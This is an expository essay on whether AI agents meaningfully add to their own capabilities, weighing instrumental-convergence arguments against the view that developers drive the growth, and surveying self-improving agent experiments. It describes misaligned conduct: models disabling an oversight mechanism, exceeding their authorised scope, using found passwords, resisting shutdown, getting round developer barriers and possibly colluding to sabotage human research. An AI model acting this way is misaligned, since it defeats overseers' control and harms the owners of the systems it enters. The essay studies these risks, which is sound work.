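# Agent-initiated and developer-driven capability growth as sources of AI risk

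## What an agent gains for itself and what its developer gives it

In *developer-driven growth*, an AI system becomes more capable because the company that builds it trains it further, gives it better software or allows it into more places. In *agent-driven growth*, the system itself, while working towards some goal, gathers tools, information, computing power or access that nobody asked it to gather. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much agent-driven growth adds to developer-driven growth, and this affects whether they look for danger in what companies choose to build or in what a system does once it is running.

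### How a developer makes an agent

A current AI agent is built around a *model*, a large network of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Training sets these strengths, which are recorded as numbers called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, partly by rewarding the outputs it wants and penalising those it doesn't. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed unless the model is trained further. A model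 can read a manual during a job and use what it has read, but this doesn't change its weights.

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A developer turns it into an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, by adding a *scaffold*, which is software that gives the model a memory, tools such as a browser or a command line, and a loop in which to act. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in more detail. The scaffold, which the paper and many engineers call a harness, assembles the information the model needs. The model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the information for the next step. Whoever assigns the job supplies the objective, limits, resources, permissions, and a test of when the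 work is finished.

A developer who wants an agent to repair a faulty program might give it a copy of the code, a command line, fifty dollars' worth of computing and permission to edit the files in one folder. All of these except the permission are *resources*, meaning whatever a model can draw on beyond its weights. Resources include compute, money, tools, information, passwords, network access, the help of other agents and the scaffold.

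What an agent can do is different from what it is allowed to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines "affordances" as the resources and opportunities that an environment offers a system, and "permissions" as what the system has authority to do with them. An agent that runs on a machine with a working internet connection but has been told not to use it has the affordance without the permission. A good deal of agent-driven growth happens when agents use affordances they don't have permission to use.

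An agent's resources can matter as much as its weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose workings a model has to discover by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second scaffold, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the first.

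An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained from much the same change, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It went from solving at most the first level of one game to solving all six. Neither case involved retraining, and such results are not unusual. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed many such additions and expressed the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. Most of the additions had a gain above five.

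People made all these gains, but they show why an agent that cannot change its own weights might still make itself more capable. A tool or a store of information can help a model regardless of who added it.

### Who started it, who carried it out, who approved it

"The AI improved itself" can describe several different events, depending on who started the change, who carried it out, and who, if anyone, approved it. These may be different parties, as the following invented cases show.

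| The gain | Started by | Carried out by | Approved by | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a better model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer-driven |
| A company orders an agent to rewrite the agent's own search tool, and the new tool works better | Developer | Agent | Developer | Developer-driven |
| An agent asks for a larger computing budget and gets it | Agent | Developer | Developer | Developer-driven |
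| An agent with general leave to install software downloads a statistics package that nobody mentioned | Agent | Agent | Developer, in advance | Agent-driven |
| An agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a second machine | Agent | Agent | Nobody | Agent-driven |

Growth counts as agent-driven when the agent both started the change and carried it out, as a means to some goal it was pursuing. The second case is therefore developer-driven, even though an agent did all the work, because the company wanted the improvement and asked for it. This distinction will matter for AI companies that use agents in their own research. Approval does not determine who drove a gain, but it does distinguish the downloaded package, which was allowed, from the borrowed password, which was not. Agents can add to their own abilities without breaking any rules, and probably do so many times a day wherever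 programmers use them.

Some events are hard to classify. Stix and colleagues urge developers to prepare for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access or wider permissions. Although a person grants the access, as with the larger budget in the third case, this belongs with the password, because someone who approves a request after being given a false account of it has not approved what the system then does. Instructions can also make it unclear who initiated a step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs" and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The researchers did not ask for that step, but they came closer to asking for it than if they had only set a task.

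The usual explanation for why an agent would start gathering things is instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains this as the idea that certain means, including resources and information, serve a very wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a thing's usefulness to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone how far.

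### Measuring what an agent adds

To ask how much a gain matters is to ask what the system could have done without it. That difference is the gain's *added contribution*. Write C(w, r) for what a model with weights w can do with resources r, where C might be the number of tasks it solves out of a fixed set. If the agent takes some further resource a for itself, it contributes

C(w, r + a) − C(w, r).

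The developer, meanwhile, brings out a new model, with new weights w′ and usually a new set of resources r′. That step contributes

C(w′, r′) − C(w, r).

Both differences are measured from the same baseline, the old model with what its developer had given it. In the agent's formula, w stays fixed because a running agent usually adds to its resources without changing its weights. If an agent retrained itself, the formula would need a new w as well.

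The idea has a close precedent in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, where Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues separate a system's "contextual" capabilities from its "reachable" ones. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do right now with what it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with anything it could eventually make available to itself. Their example is a model such as GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there, so six-digit addition is reachable. In the notation above, the browser belongs to r because the developer supplied it, and the calculator belongs to a because the model found it. The model could not have found the calculator without the browser.

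Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with the resources its developer provided. While working, it takes extra computing time and files that it was not given, and with these it solves 46. A year later, the developer releases a successor that solves 70 of the tasks with the resources provided and 82 when it also takes resources for itself.

| | As supplied | With what it took | The agent's addition |
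|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Successor | 70 | 82 | 12 |

The developer's step from 40 to 70 adds 30 tasks. The agent's own addition is smaller, but it doubled from 6 tasks for the first model to 12 for the successor. The successor may have acquired more extras or made better use of the same ones, and only a test that gave both models identical extras could show which.

The split of credit between the developer and the agent also depends on which change is counted first. The rise from 40 to 82 is 42 tasks. If the new model is counted first, the developer gets credit for 30 and the agent for 12. If the resources the agent took are counted first, the agent gets credit for 6 and the developer for 36. The credit for six tasks shifts because they need both the better model and the extra resources. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree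 about whether the agent's part was about a seventh of the total or more than a quarter.

ARC-AGI-3 scores are a real example of the developer's contribution. On the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, as TNW notes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so changing only the model added about 55 points. The second scaffold added about 37 more, bringing Astra to 99.9%. Widely repeated comparisons set Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 99.9%, as if the new model accounted for the whole rise (TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this). All 92 points are developer-driven, but the same mistake is easy to make with agents when a system performs well and nobody has checked what it had available.

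The agent's addition also depends on r, which stands for what the developer actually gave the agent. That may be far less than what the developer owns. If the developer would have handed over the same files a week later, the agent has gained a week's head start, but if the developer had decided never to hand them over, the addition lasts for as long as the agent keeps the files. C is also a simplification. Sharkey and colleagues point out that capability has many dimensions, so a system that is weaker overall may have abilities that a stronger one lacks, and a count of solved tasks doesn't show which ones they are.

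### A small gain in capability can be a large gain in risk

If the agent repairing the faulty program comes across an administrator's password and keeps it, it may solve exactly as many tasks as before, but it can now also delete the customer records. Its added contribution by the measure above would then be zero, even though it could do much more harm. Conversely, an agent that downloads a public statistics package may solve many more problems and be hardly any more dangerous.

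Risk depends on more than capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for the worst case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The systems must be capable enough, they must have a propensity to use their capabilities harmfully, and people must have deployed them where they "have or can gain" the access to cause harm. The phrase "can gain" allows for agent-driven growth. Sharkey and colleagues similarly note that the potential harm from a system can rise with the affordances available to it even if its absolute capabilities, meaning what it could do given any resources whatever, stay constant. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has model providers examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk in their own right.

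A more capable model is not necessarily more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one company's test of its own models, and Astra may still overstep in other situations. But the results show that the formula for the agent's contribution omits how often the agent takes anything for itself. The successor in the invented example could add 12 tasks this way, but it would add none if it never took anything.

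The dispute over agent-driven growth concerns both how much capability an agent adds and how much risk it adds, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Sceptics hold that agents add little, because developers already make their systems about as capable as they know how. They think the danger, however large, comes from the models that companies decide to train and deploy. Their opponents reply that developers deliberately hold back resources and access, which a running agent can take. Taking them may greatly increase the damage the agent can cause, even if it adds little to the number of tasks the agent can do.

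## The self-improving machine and the objection that developers do the improving

The sceptics are partly answering an older idea, that a machine able to improve itself would soon surpass its makers. The classic version comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

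The argument assumes that the improvements do not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine adds 10 points to its successor on some scale of ability, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never reaches 20 points. If each machine instead adds 10% more than the one before, the total gain grows without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, later treated this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and called it an open problem.

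Good also did not explain why the machine would design better machines. His argument applies equally if an engineer orders each new design, in which case the growth is developer-driven even though machines do all the designing.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to improve itself and gather resources unless someone designs it not to. He called such tendencies "drives". In a short talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot built to play chess. A faster way of searching through moves helps the robot in every future game, so a change to its own software is worth far more to it than a clever move that helps it win one game.

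The same fact makes self-modification risky. A change that slightly altered the robot's goal would also affect everything it did afterwards, and the harm, judged by its present goal, would never end. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely and work out exactly what their goals are before they modify themselves.

His argument that the robot would seek resources is simpler. More space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to care who owns them. Without careful design, he says, the robot would break into other machines, copy itself and resist attempts to turn it off.

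Omohundro also considered forbidding self-improvement. A designer might put the robot's code behind a barrier in the operating system, or give the robot a kind of revulsion at altering itself. He thought a sufficiently intelligent system would treat either measure as a problem to solve. It might build a second agent to run the improved calculations, or add a new layer of software on top of its own code and improve that. He thought it was hopeless to try to block every such route, and better to make sure that self-improving systems behave well. This was a conjecture about very powerful systems, and he offered no experiment to support it. But it describes an agent getting something its developer has withheld, which is the central issue in the later dispute.

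### Bostrom's version and its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and stated it more carefully. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might value nothing except calculating the digits of pi. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

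He allows that some agents may have no reason to become cleverer. Intelligence and knowledge take time and effort to acquire and use up storage and processing, so an agent may do better without them. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for expertise of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its brain.

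Bostrom also cites the standard way of valuing information, which is to subtract the result an agent can expect from its best decisions without the information from the result it can expect from its best decisions with it. Information that changes no decision has no value. The same kind of subtraction gives an agent's added contribution.

He makes similar allowances for resources. Acquiring more of them may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful. Competitors of similar strength may also already hold what the agent could have taken.

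His strongest claim about cognitive enhancement concerns only an agent that has fairly unlimited goals and is in a position to become the first *superintelligence*, a system far beyond human ability. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so becoming more intelligent would be extremely valuable to it. An agent that has until this evening to repair a faulty program is not in that position.

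In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he put the process of repeated improvement into a rough equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the "optimisation power" applied to it, meaning the amount of skilled effort, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Write I for intelligence, D for the effort of developers and other outsiders, A for the system's own effort, and R for recalcitrance. Then

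dI/dt = (D + A) / R.

At first A is close to zero, and progress depends on people. If A grows in proportion to I while R stays the same, growth eventually becomes exponential. If each improvement also makes the next one harder, so that R grows in proportion to I as well, the system's own effort produces only steady progress. The equation therefore doesn't predict an explosion by itself. The outcome depends on how A and R change, which nobody knew in 2014.

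Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. In the classic story, the developer builds a system good enough to reach the crossover, and the agent then makes nearly all the later improvements, which take it from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

A real company could reach the crossover less dramatically, because the term A includes any work that a system does on its own improvement, even work that the developer ordered. If a company's agents did most of its research, exactly as they were told, the company would pass the crossover without any agent-driven growth.

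### How strong the reason is

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words, and other researchers have tried to state the argument mathematically. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and built a model in which an agent divides resources among the regions of an imaginary world. Tarsney points out that such a model can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations, because its results depend on the world it assumes.

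Tarsney set out to assume less. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and assumes that the agent always takes the option with the best expected result by those goals. He describes each position the agent could be in by the gambles it offers, where a gamble is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every gamble that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first than the second, though it isn't certain to, because the extra gambles may not serve its goals.

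If a position extends the agent's options in every direction, so that it could do better whatever its goal, the agent will choose that position with probability one. Money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, though Tarsney admits that saying they help with *every* goal takes a good deal of idealisation. Free information also fits the pattern, since it cannot reduce an agent's options when the agent can always ignore it.

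Real choices are seldom so simple, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. A small case adapted from Tarsney's proof shows the difficulty. There are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two positions.

| | Rule out one outcome (the other three equally likely) | Favour one outcome (probability 1/2, the others 1/6 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with any outcome except one | Satisfied for certain | Satisfied 5 times in 6 |
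| Agent that cares about only one outcome | Satisfied 1 time in 3 | Satisfied 1 time in 2 |

The easily pleased agent does better by ruling out the outcome it dislikes, while the demanding agent does better by favouring the one it wants. Without knowing something about their goals, we cannot say which position gives an agent more power in a sense that predicts its choice. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position avoids this problem.

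He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction. In a world much like ours, where even the most powerful cannot get close to absolute power and pursuing it carries serious risks, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. The thesis is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because nearly any goal would make such power attractive.

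The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered an agent with random desires in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow found only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. The agent leans towards keeping its present desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", but Gallow would give no better than even odds that it acts to promote its own survival. He found no bias towards self-improvement or gathering resources, the tendencies that agent-driven growth depends on.

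Gallow also objects that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, results like Tarsney's are true but uninteresting, because such power is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent will accept some loss or risk to get into a stronger position. He makes clear that he has not shown that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. Developers train their systems towards particular behaviour, and training might make a system averse to seeking power.

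Whether an agent takes a resource therefore depends heavily on the effort and risk involved. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then keep using extra resources to check that there really are 32. Each check brings only a tiny benefit, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. An agent that can reach an idle machine with a single command is in a similar position, and even a weak reason might be enough for it to take the machine. It would need a much stronger reason if it had to deceive its operators and risk a shutdown.

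### The redundancy objection

Good and Bostrom compare a self-improving machine with one that stays as it is. The redundancy objection compares it with what its developer would have built in the meantime. People usually make the objection in pieces, which fit together as follows:

1. Competition makes developers raise the capability of their systems about as fast as they can.
2. Developers have more computing power, data and skilled staff than any agent could gather for itself.
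3. The things that would help an agent pursue its goal are the things that developers are already trying to provide.
4. These things will therefore arrive sooner from the developer than from the agent's own efforts.

If all four are true, agent-driven growth adds little, because AI systems would reach nearly the same capability at nearly the same time without the agent's efforts.

The objection goes back to a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, held on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local rise in the ability of one AI system. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky explains that by "fast" he means weeks or hours, and that the system would end up far more intelligent than anything else around.

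Hanson answered as an economist. His essay *Fund UberTool?*, which opens his collected debate with Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary company whose tools are so good at improving one another that it could outgrow the rest of the economy. He then asks whether Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, had run something like it. In the 1960s, Engelbart hoped that better computer tools would help his team build still better ones. Many of his ideas spread to everybody, but his team never pulled away from the rest of the world.

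Hanson thought that AI would develop in much the same way. Progress would come from many small advances by different groups, which would buy from and copy one another, so no single system working on itself could outpace them all. He accepted that AI would help to improve AI, but doubted that this would happen in one place or as quickly as Yudkowsky expected.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI can help improve AI without a self-improving agent. He described AI research as a set of tasks, such as proposing designs, running experiments and checking results, which developers can automate one at a time. Better AI tools can then speed up the development of even better ones. The system that does the research need not be the one it improves, and neither needs to be an agent that changes itself to serve its own goal.

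Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related point in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He expects self-improvement to look like AI systems doing research and development much as people do. He expects them to get better at it gradually, with no particular day on which an AI becomes clever enough to improve itself.

Drexler and Christiano both allow for very rapid progress, and neither finds this reassuring. They reject the idea that one system would break away through its own private efforts. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, grants part of the same point, saying that people might create dangerous superintelligent systems with no help from the systems themselves. Bostrom's remark about expert advice also supports the objection. An agent whose developer releases a better model every few months may have little reason to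 do that work itself.

### What developers hold back

Competition does seem to push developers hard. Salib notes that the leading American companies continued despite calls for a pause, and that one of their main reasons was that Chinese competitors would not stop. But companies also compete on price, speed and reliability. A company may sell a smaller model than it could build, or limit how long a model works on each request, because customers won't pay for more. At most, "as fast as they can" applies to the best model in the laboratory, and the agent a customer runs may be some way behind it.

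The premise about computing power, data and staff is strong when the improvement means training new weights. An agent that took over a few hundred ordinary machines would have far fewer chips and far less money than training requires, and an escaped agent would face the same disadvantage against its developer's later models. One reader, in a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judges that computing power has turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky expected. If so, whoever owns the chips has the advantage. The premise is much less relevant to gaining resources, because an agent can benefit from a small share of computing power without having more than its developer. If the agent runs inside the developer's data centre, the machines it could take may even be the developer's.

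The third premise, that developers are already trying to provide what an agent would seek, is the weakest. Developers do try to put as much skill as they can into the weights, but they deliberately withhold many other things. They test models in isolated environments without internet access, limit spending and time, and train models to refuse certain requests. They may also release a model to only a few customers.

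Developers set some of these limits because computing power is expensive, and they may relax them as prices fall. They set others because they think giving the model the resource would be dangerous, and a more capable model may be a reason to tighten those. Developers cannot supply some resources at all because they belong to someone else. Even under intense competition, no company can lawfully give its agent the password to a stranger's server. An agent that finds and uses that password gains access that its developer could not lawfully have given it later.

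A developer's next model may arrive in six months, while an agent's job may last an afternoon, so the new model doesn't help the agent working today. The comparison in the fourth premise therefore makes more sense for AI progress as a whole than for a particular system in the middle of a task.

The main reply to the redundancy objection is that developers work on improving an agent's skill but withhold resources, so an agent that seeks to become more effective has most to gain from the resources its developer withheld. In the notation of the added contribution, competition improves the weights, w, but doesn't raise the supplied resources, r, to the level the agent could use. Better weights may also make a withheld resource more valuable.

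Parts of this reply are in the literature. Omohundro described a system that gets around its designers' barriers. Tarsney gives some formal support to the claim that all-purpose resources help with a very wide range of goals. Stix and colleagues distinguish what an agent can use from what it is allowed to use, and Sharkey and colleagues define a system's reachable capabilities to include whatever it could do with things it could get for itself.

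However, the claim that a developer's restrictions direct an agent's efforts towards the restricted things is an inference. The convergence thesis does not imply that an agent would find a forbidden resource more attractive than a permitted one. The agent already has the permitted ones, so a larger share of what it could still gain is likely to be forbidden. But it might find everything it needs among the tools it has, or fail at the job without looking further.

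The claim that such gains escape evaluation is also an inference. If a developer tests a model with certain resources and the agent later works with more, the test measured a weaker system than the one that is running. But the developer can test the model with more tools, time and computing power than they plan to give it after release, and so learn in advance what the extra resources would do. This works best for resources the developer can foresee, and is harder for those they can't, such as a password that someone later leaves in a file.

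Developers have given their agents more access over time, including browsers, command lines and customers' accounts, so a sceptic can still reasonably reply that some of what an agent takes today may be access it would have been given later. The barriers may also hold, or the agent may not be inclined to test them. Tarsney allows that a strong enough aversion could stop an agent from seeking power even when power would serve its other goals.

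The redundancy objection is therefore fairly convincing about skill. Developers' efforts probably affect how soon some AI system can do a difficult piece of mathematics or engineering far more than anything an agent learns while working. The objection is much less convincing about access, because developers are not racing to give agents everything they could use.

### Whether an AI would fear its successor

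Peter Salib, a law professor, has a different reason for doubting that AI systems will improve themselves. He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that made it for the same reasons it would threaten people. The two systems might have different goals, and the stronger one would have reason to take resources and remove obstacles. When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it acts as if it were afraid.

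Salib imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The steel collector begins to take apart the hardware that the paperclip maker runs on. Salib doubts that giving the new system the same goal would prevent this. If training rewarded the first AI only for paperclips that it made itself, a copy of that goal would make the new system want credit for its own paperclips, and the two would be rivals.

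Two AI systems trained on the same reward might still end up with different goals, because training can teach a system to pursue something that only correlated with the reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so every key was useful. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently come to value the keys themselves. An AI that trained a successor would run the same risk, and it could not copy its own learned goals into the successor, because nobody knows how to find them among billions of weights.

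According to Salib, whether an AI would act on this danger depends on the order in which three abilities appear, and there are six possible orders. The abilities are improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and *alignment*, which here means making an improved system share the goals of the system that made it.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
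|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Risk recognition, self-improvement, alignment | Holds off until it solves alignment | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, self-improvement | Holds off until it has both of the other abilities | Low |
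| Alignment, risk recognition, self-improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, risk recognition | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the most likely order by far is risk recognition, then self-improvement, then alignment, because he expects easier abilities to come first. To recognise the risk, a system needs to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it also needs to be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. People show the same pattern. Most can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, a few can advance the technology, and no one has solved alignment.

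If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, the three orders in which alignment comes before self-improvement would be more likely. Salib argues that this would be good news, because people can already improve AI and would probably solve alignment soon too. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AI systems get their way, but they might not, since developers can keep building stronger models regardless. He also suggests that a few capable systems might work together to sabotage human research, partly because companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

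The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used formal models to reach a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Salib, those models assume that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gathering power, and that it cannot solve alignment. Both assumptions are disputable, and Salib designed his argument not to rely on them.

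Salib's argument is weak where it moves from recognising a risk to acting on it. He cites GPT-4's ability to explain why a stronger AI might threaten a weaker one, but a model can explain a danger without taking it into account when it acts. The argument also requires an agent to have goals beyond its present task. If an agent is only trying to repair a program, a successor that repairs the program serves its purpose. And AI systems now do some of the research inside the companies that build them, so a system's reasons for caution may have little effect on whether its successor is built.

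The argument is also mainly about changes to weights, but an agent could become more capable in less drastic ways, such as running more copies of itself, finding better information or using better tools. People rely on calculators and search engines without worrying that these will give them different aims. Salib suggests that copies might compete if each valued only its own results, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. He also thinks a much faster system might come to have different priorities, though he calls better hardware a fairly limited and low-risk improvement and notes that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it.

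These worries are real, but an agent could reduce them by giving each copy one short task, forbidding it to make further copies, and deleting it when the task is done. Information and simple tools carry even less of the danger, because a manual or a calculator has no goals of its own. These safer improvements may never turn an ordinary system into a superintelligence, but they could still matter.

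Salib's argument therefore bears on the redundancy objection. If he is right that an agent with lasting goals has reason to avoid a more capable successor, that reason applies to the developer's next model, which may not share the current agent's goals. The agent might not regard such an upgrade as an improvement. It would have a reason to leave its weights alone and look for resources instead. For example, writing itself a program to do a calculation it kept getting wrong would make it more capable with almost none of the danger that Salib describes.

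## Agents that build their own tools and skills

An agent that keeps getting a calculation wrong can write a program for it, save the program and reuse it. Researchers have built agents that do this repeatedly while the model's weights stay fixed, and have measured how much the agents improve. In every case the researchers designed the process and gave the agent its goal. Their experiments therefore show how much an agent could gain by building up its own tools, but not whether it would do so unasked.

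### Saving programs that work

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind, which played the video game Minecraft. The researchers told it to discover as many different things as possible. OpenAI's model GPT-4 chose each task and wrote a short program to carry it out. When the program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages, along with reports from the game, such as a shortage of planks, and tried again. Once a separate copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program in a library under a description of what it did. For each later task, Voyager looked up the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, and GPT-4 could combine them into a longer program.

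To find out what the library contributed, the researchers ran Voyager with and without it. They put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it three attempts at each of four tasks. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds in the successful attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Make a diamond pickaxe | 19 rounds, 3 successes | 36 rounds, 2 successes |
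| Make a golden sword | 18 rounds, 3 successes | 30 rounds, 3 successes |
| Fill a bucket with lava | 21 rounds, 3 successes | 27 rounds, 3 successes |
| Make a compass | 18 rounds, 3 successes | 26 rounds, 3 successes |

Voyager's skill library mostly saved time on things the agent could do anyway. In the world where Voyager built the library, it helped little with simple tools, but only the version with the library made diamond tools, in one run out of three. The library also helped AutoGPT, a different agent that used the same model. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at the four tasks by itself, but succeeded in 4 of 12 with the library.

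Voyager found 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when the older GPT-3.5 did. Its library evidently did not make up for the weaker model.

*Unifying Dynamic Tool Creation and Cross-Task Experience Sharing through Cognitive Memory Architecture* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SMITH, a system that applies a similar method to more practical work. SMITH answers questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, reading files and reasoning about the results. One part of SMITH plans the work, another writes code, and a third tests the code in an isolated environment and returns the errors. SMITH saves the finished code and the steps that led to it, and looks up similar cases later.

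SMITH answered 81.8% of the 165 questions correctly. Without its store of past experience, it scored 67.9%, about 14 points lower. When the researchers instead removed the tools and worked examples that people had prepared for it, it scored 60.0%. The two losses can't be added together, because SMITH developed its own tools from the human ones. As the questions got harder, it relied less on the human examples and more on its own. Liu and colleagues saw this as real growth in ability, but they also worried that the system might drift towards the biases of its models.

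A newer model raised the score by less than the store did. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, SMITH scored 70.9%, and with the later Claude 4 Sonnet it scored 78.8%, a difference of about 8 points. (The 81.8% came from having another model choose among the answers of three models.)

SMITH also installed software packages that its designers had not set up, including ones for reading PDF files, transcribing speech and fetching financial data. This is the closest these experiments come to agent-driven growth, because the researchers had asked for answers and SMITH installed the packages to get them, although its environment allowed it to do so.

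### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent can also change the scaffold it runs in. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Each round of their process has five steps:

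1. A fixed program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the record of a task that this agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent makes the change to its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, and promising versions go on to attempt more.
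5. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The first agent had only a command line and a tool that replaced whole files. The researchers kept it simple so that improvements would be easy to see. After 80 rounds, the best version had tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one, so some of its improvement probably came from using more computing time on each task.

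Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tried weaker versions of the process. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller sample of tasks.

| Process | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
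| Keep only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Have the starting agent make every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always change the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full process | 50.0% | 38.0% |

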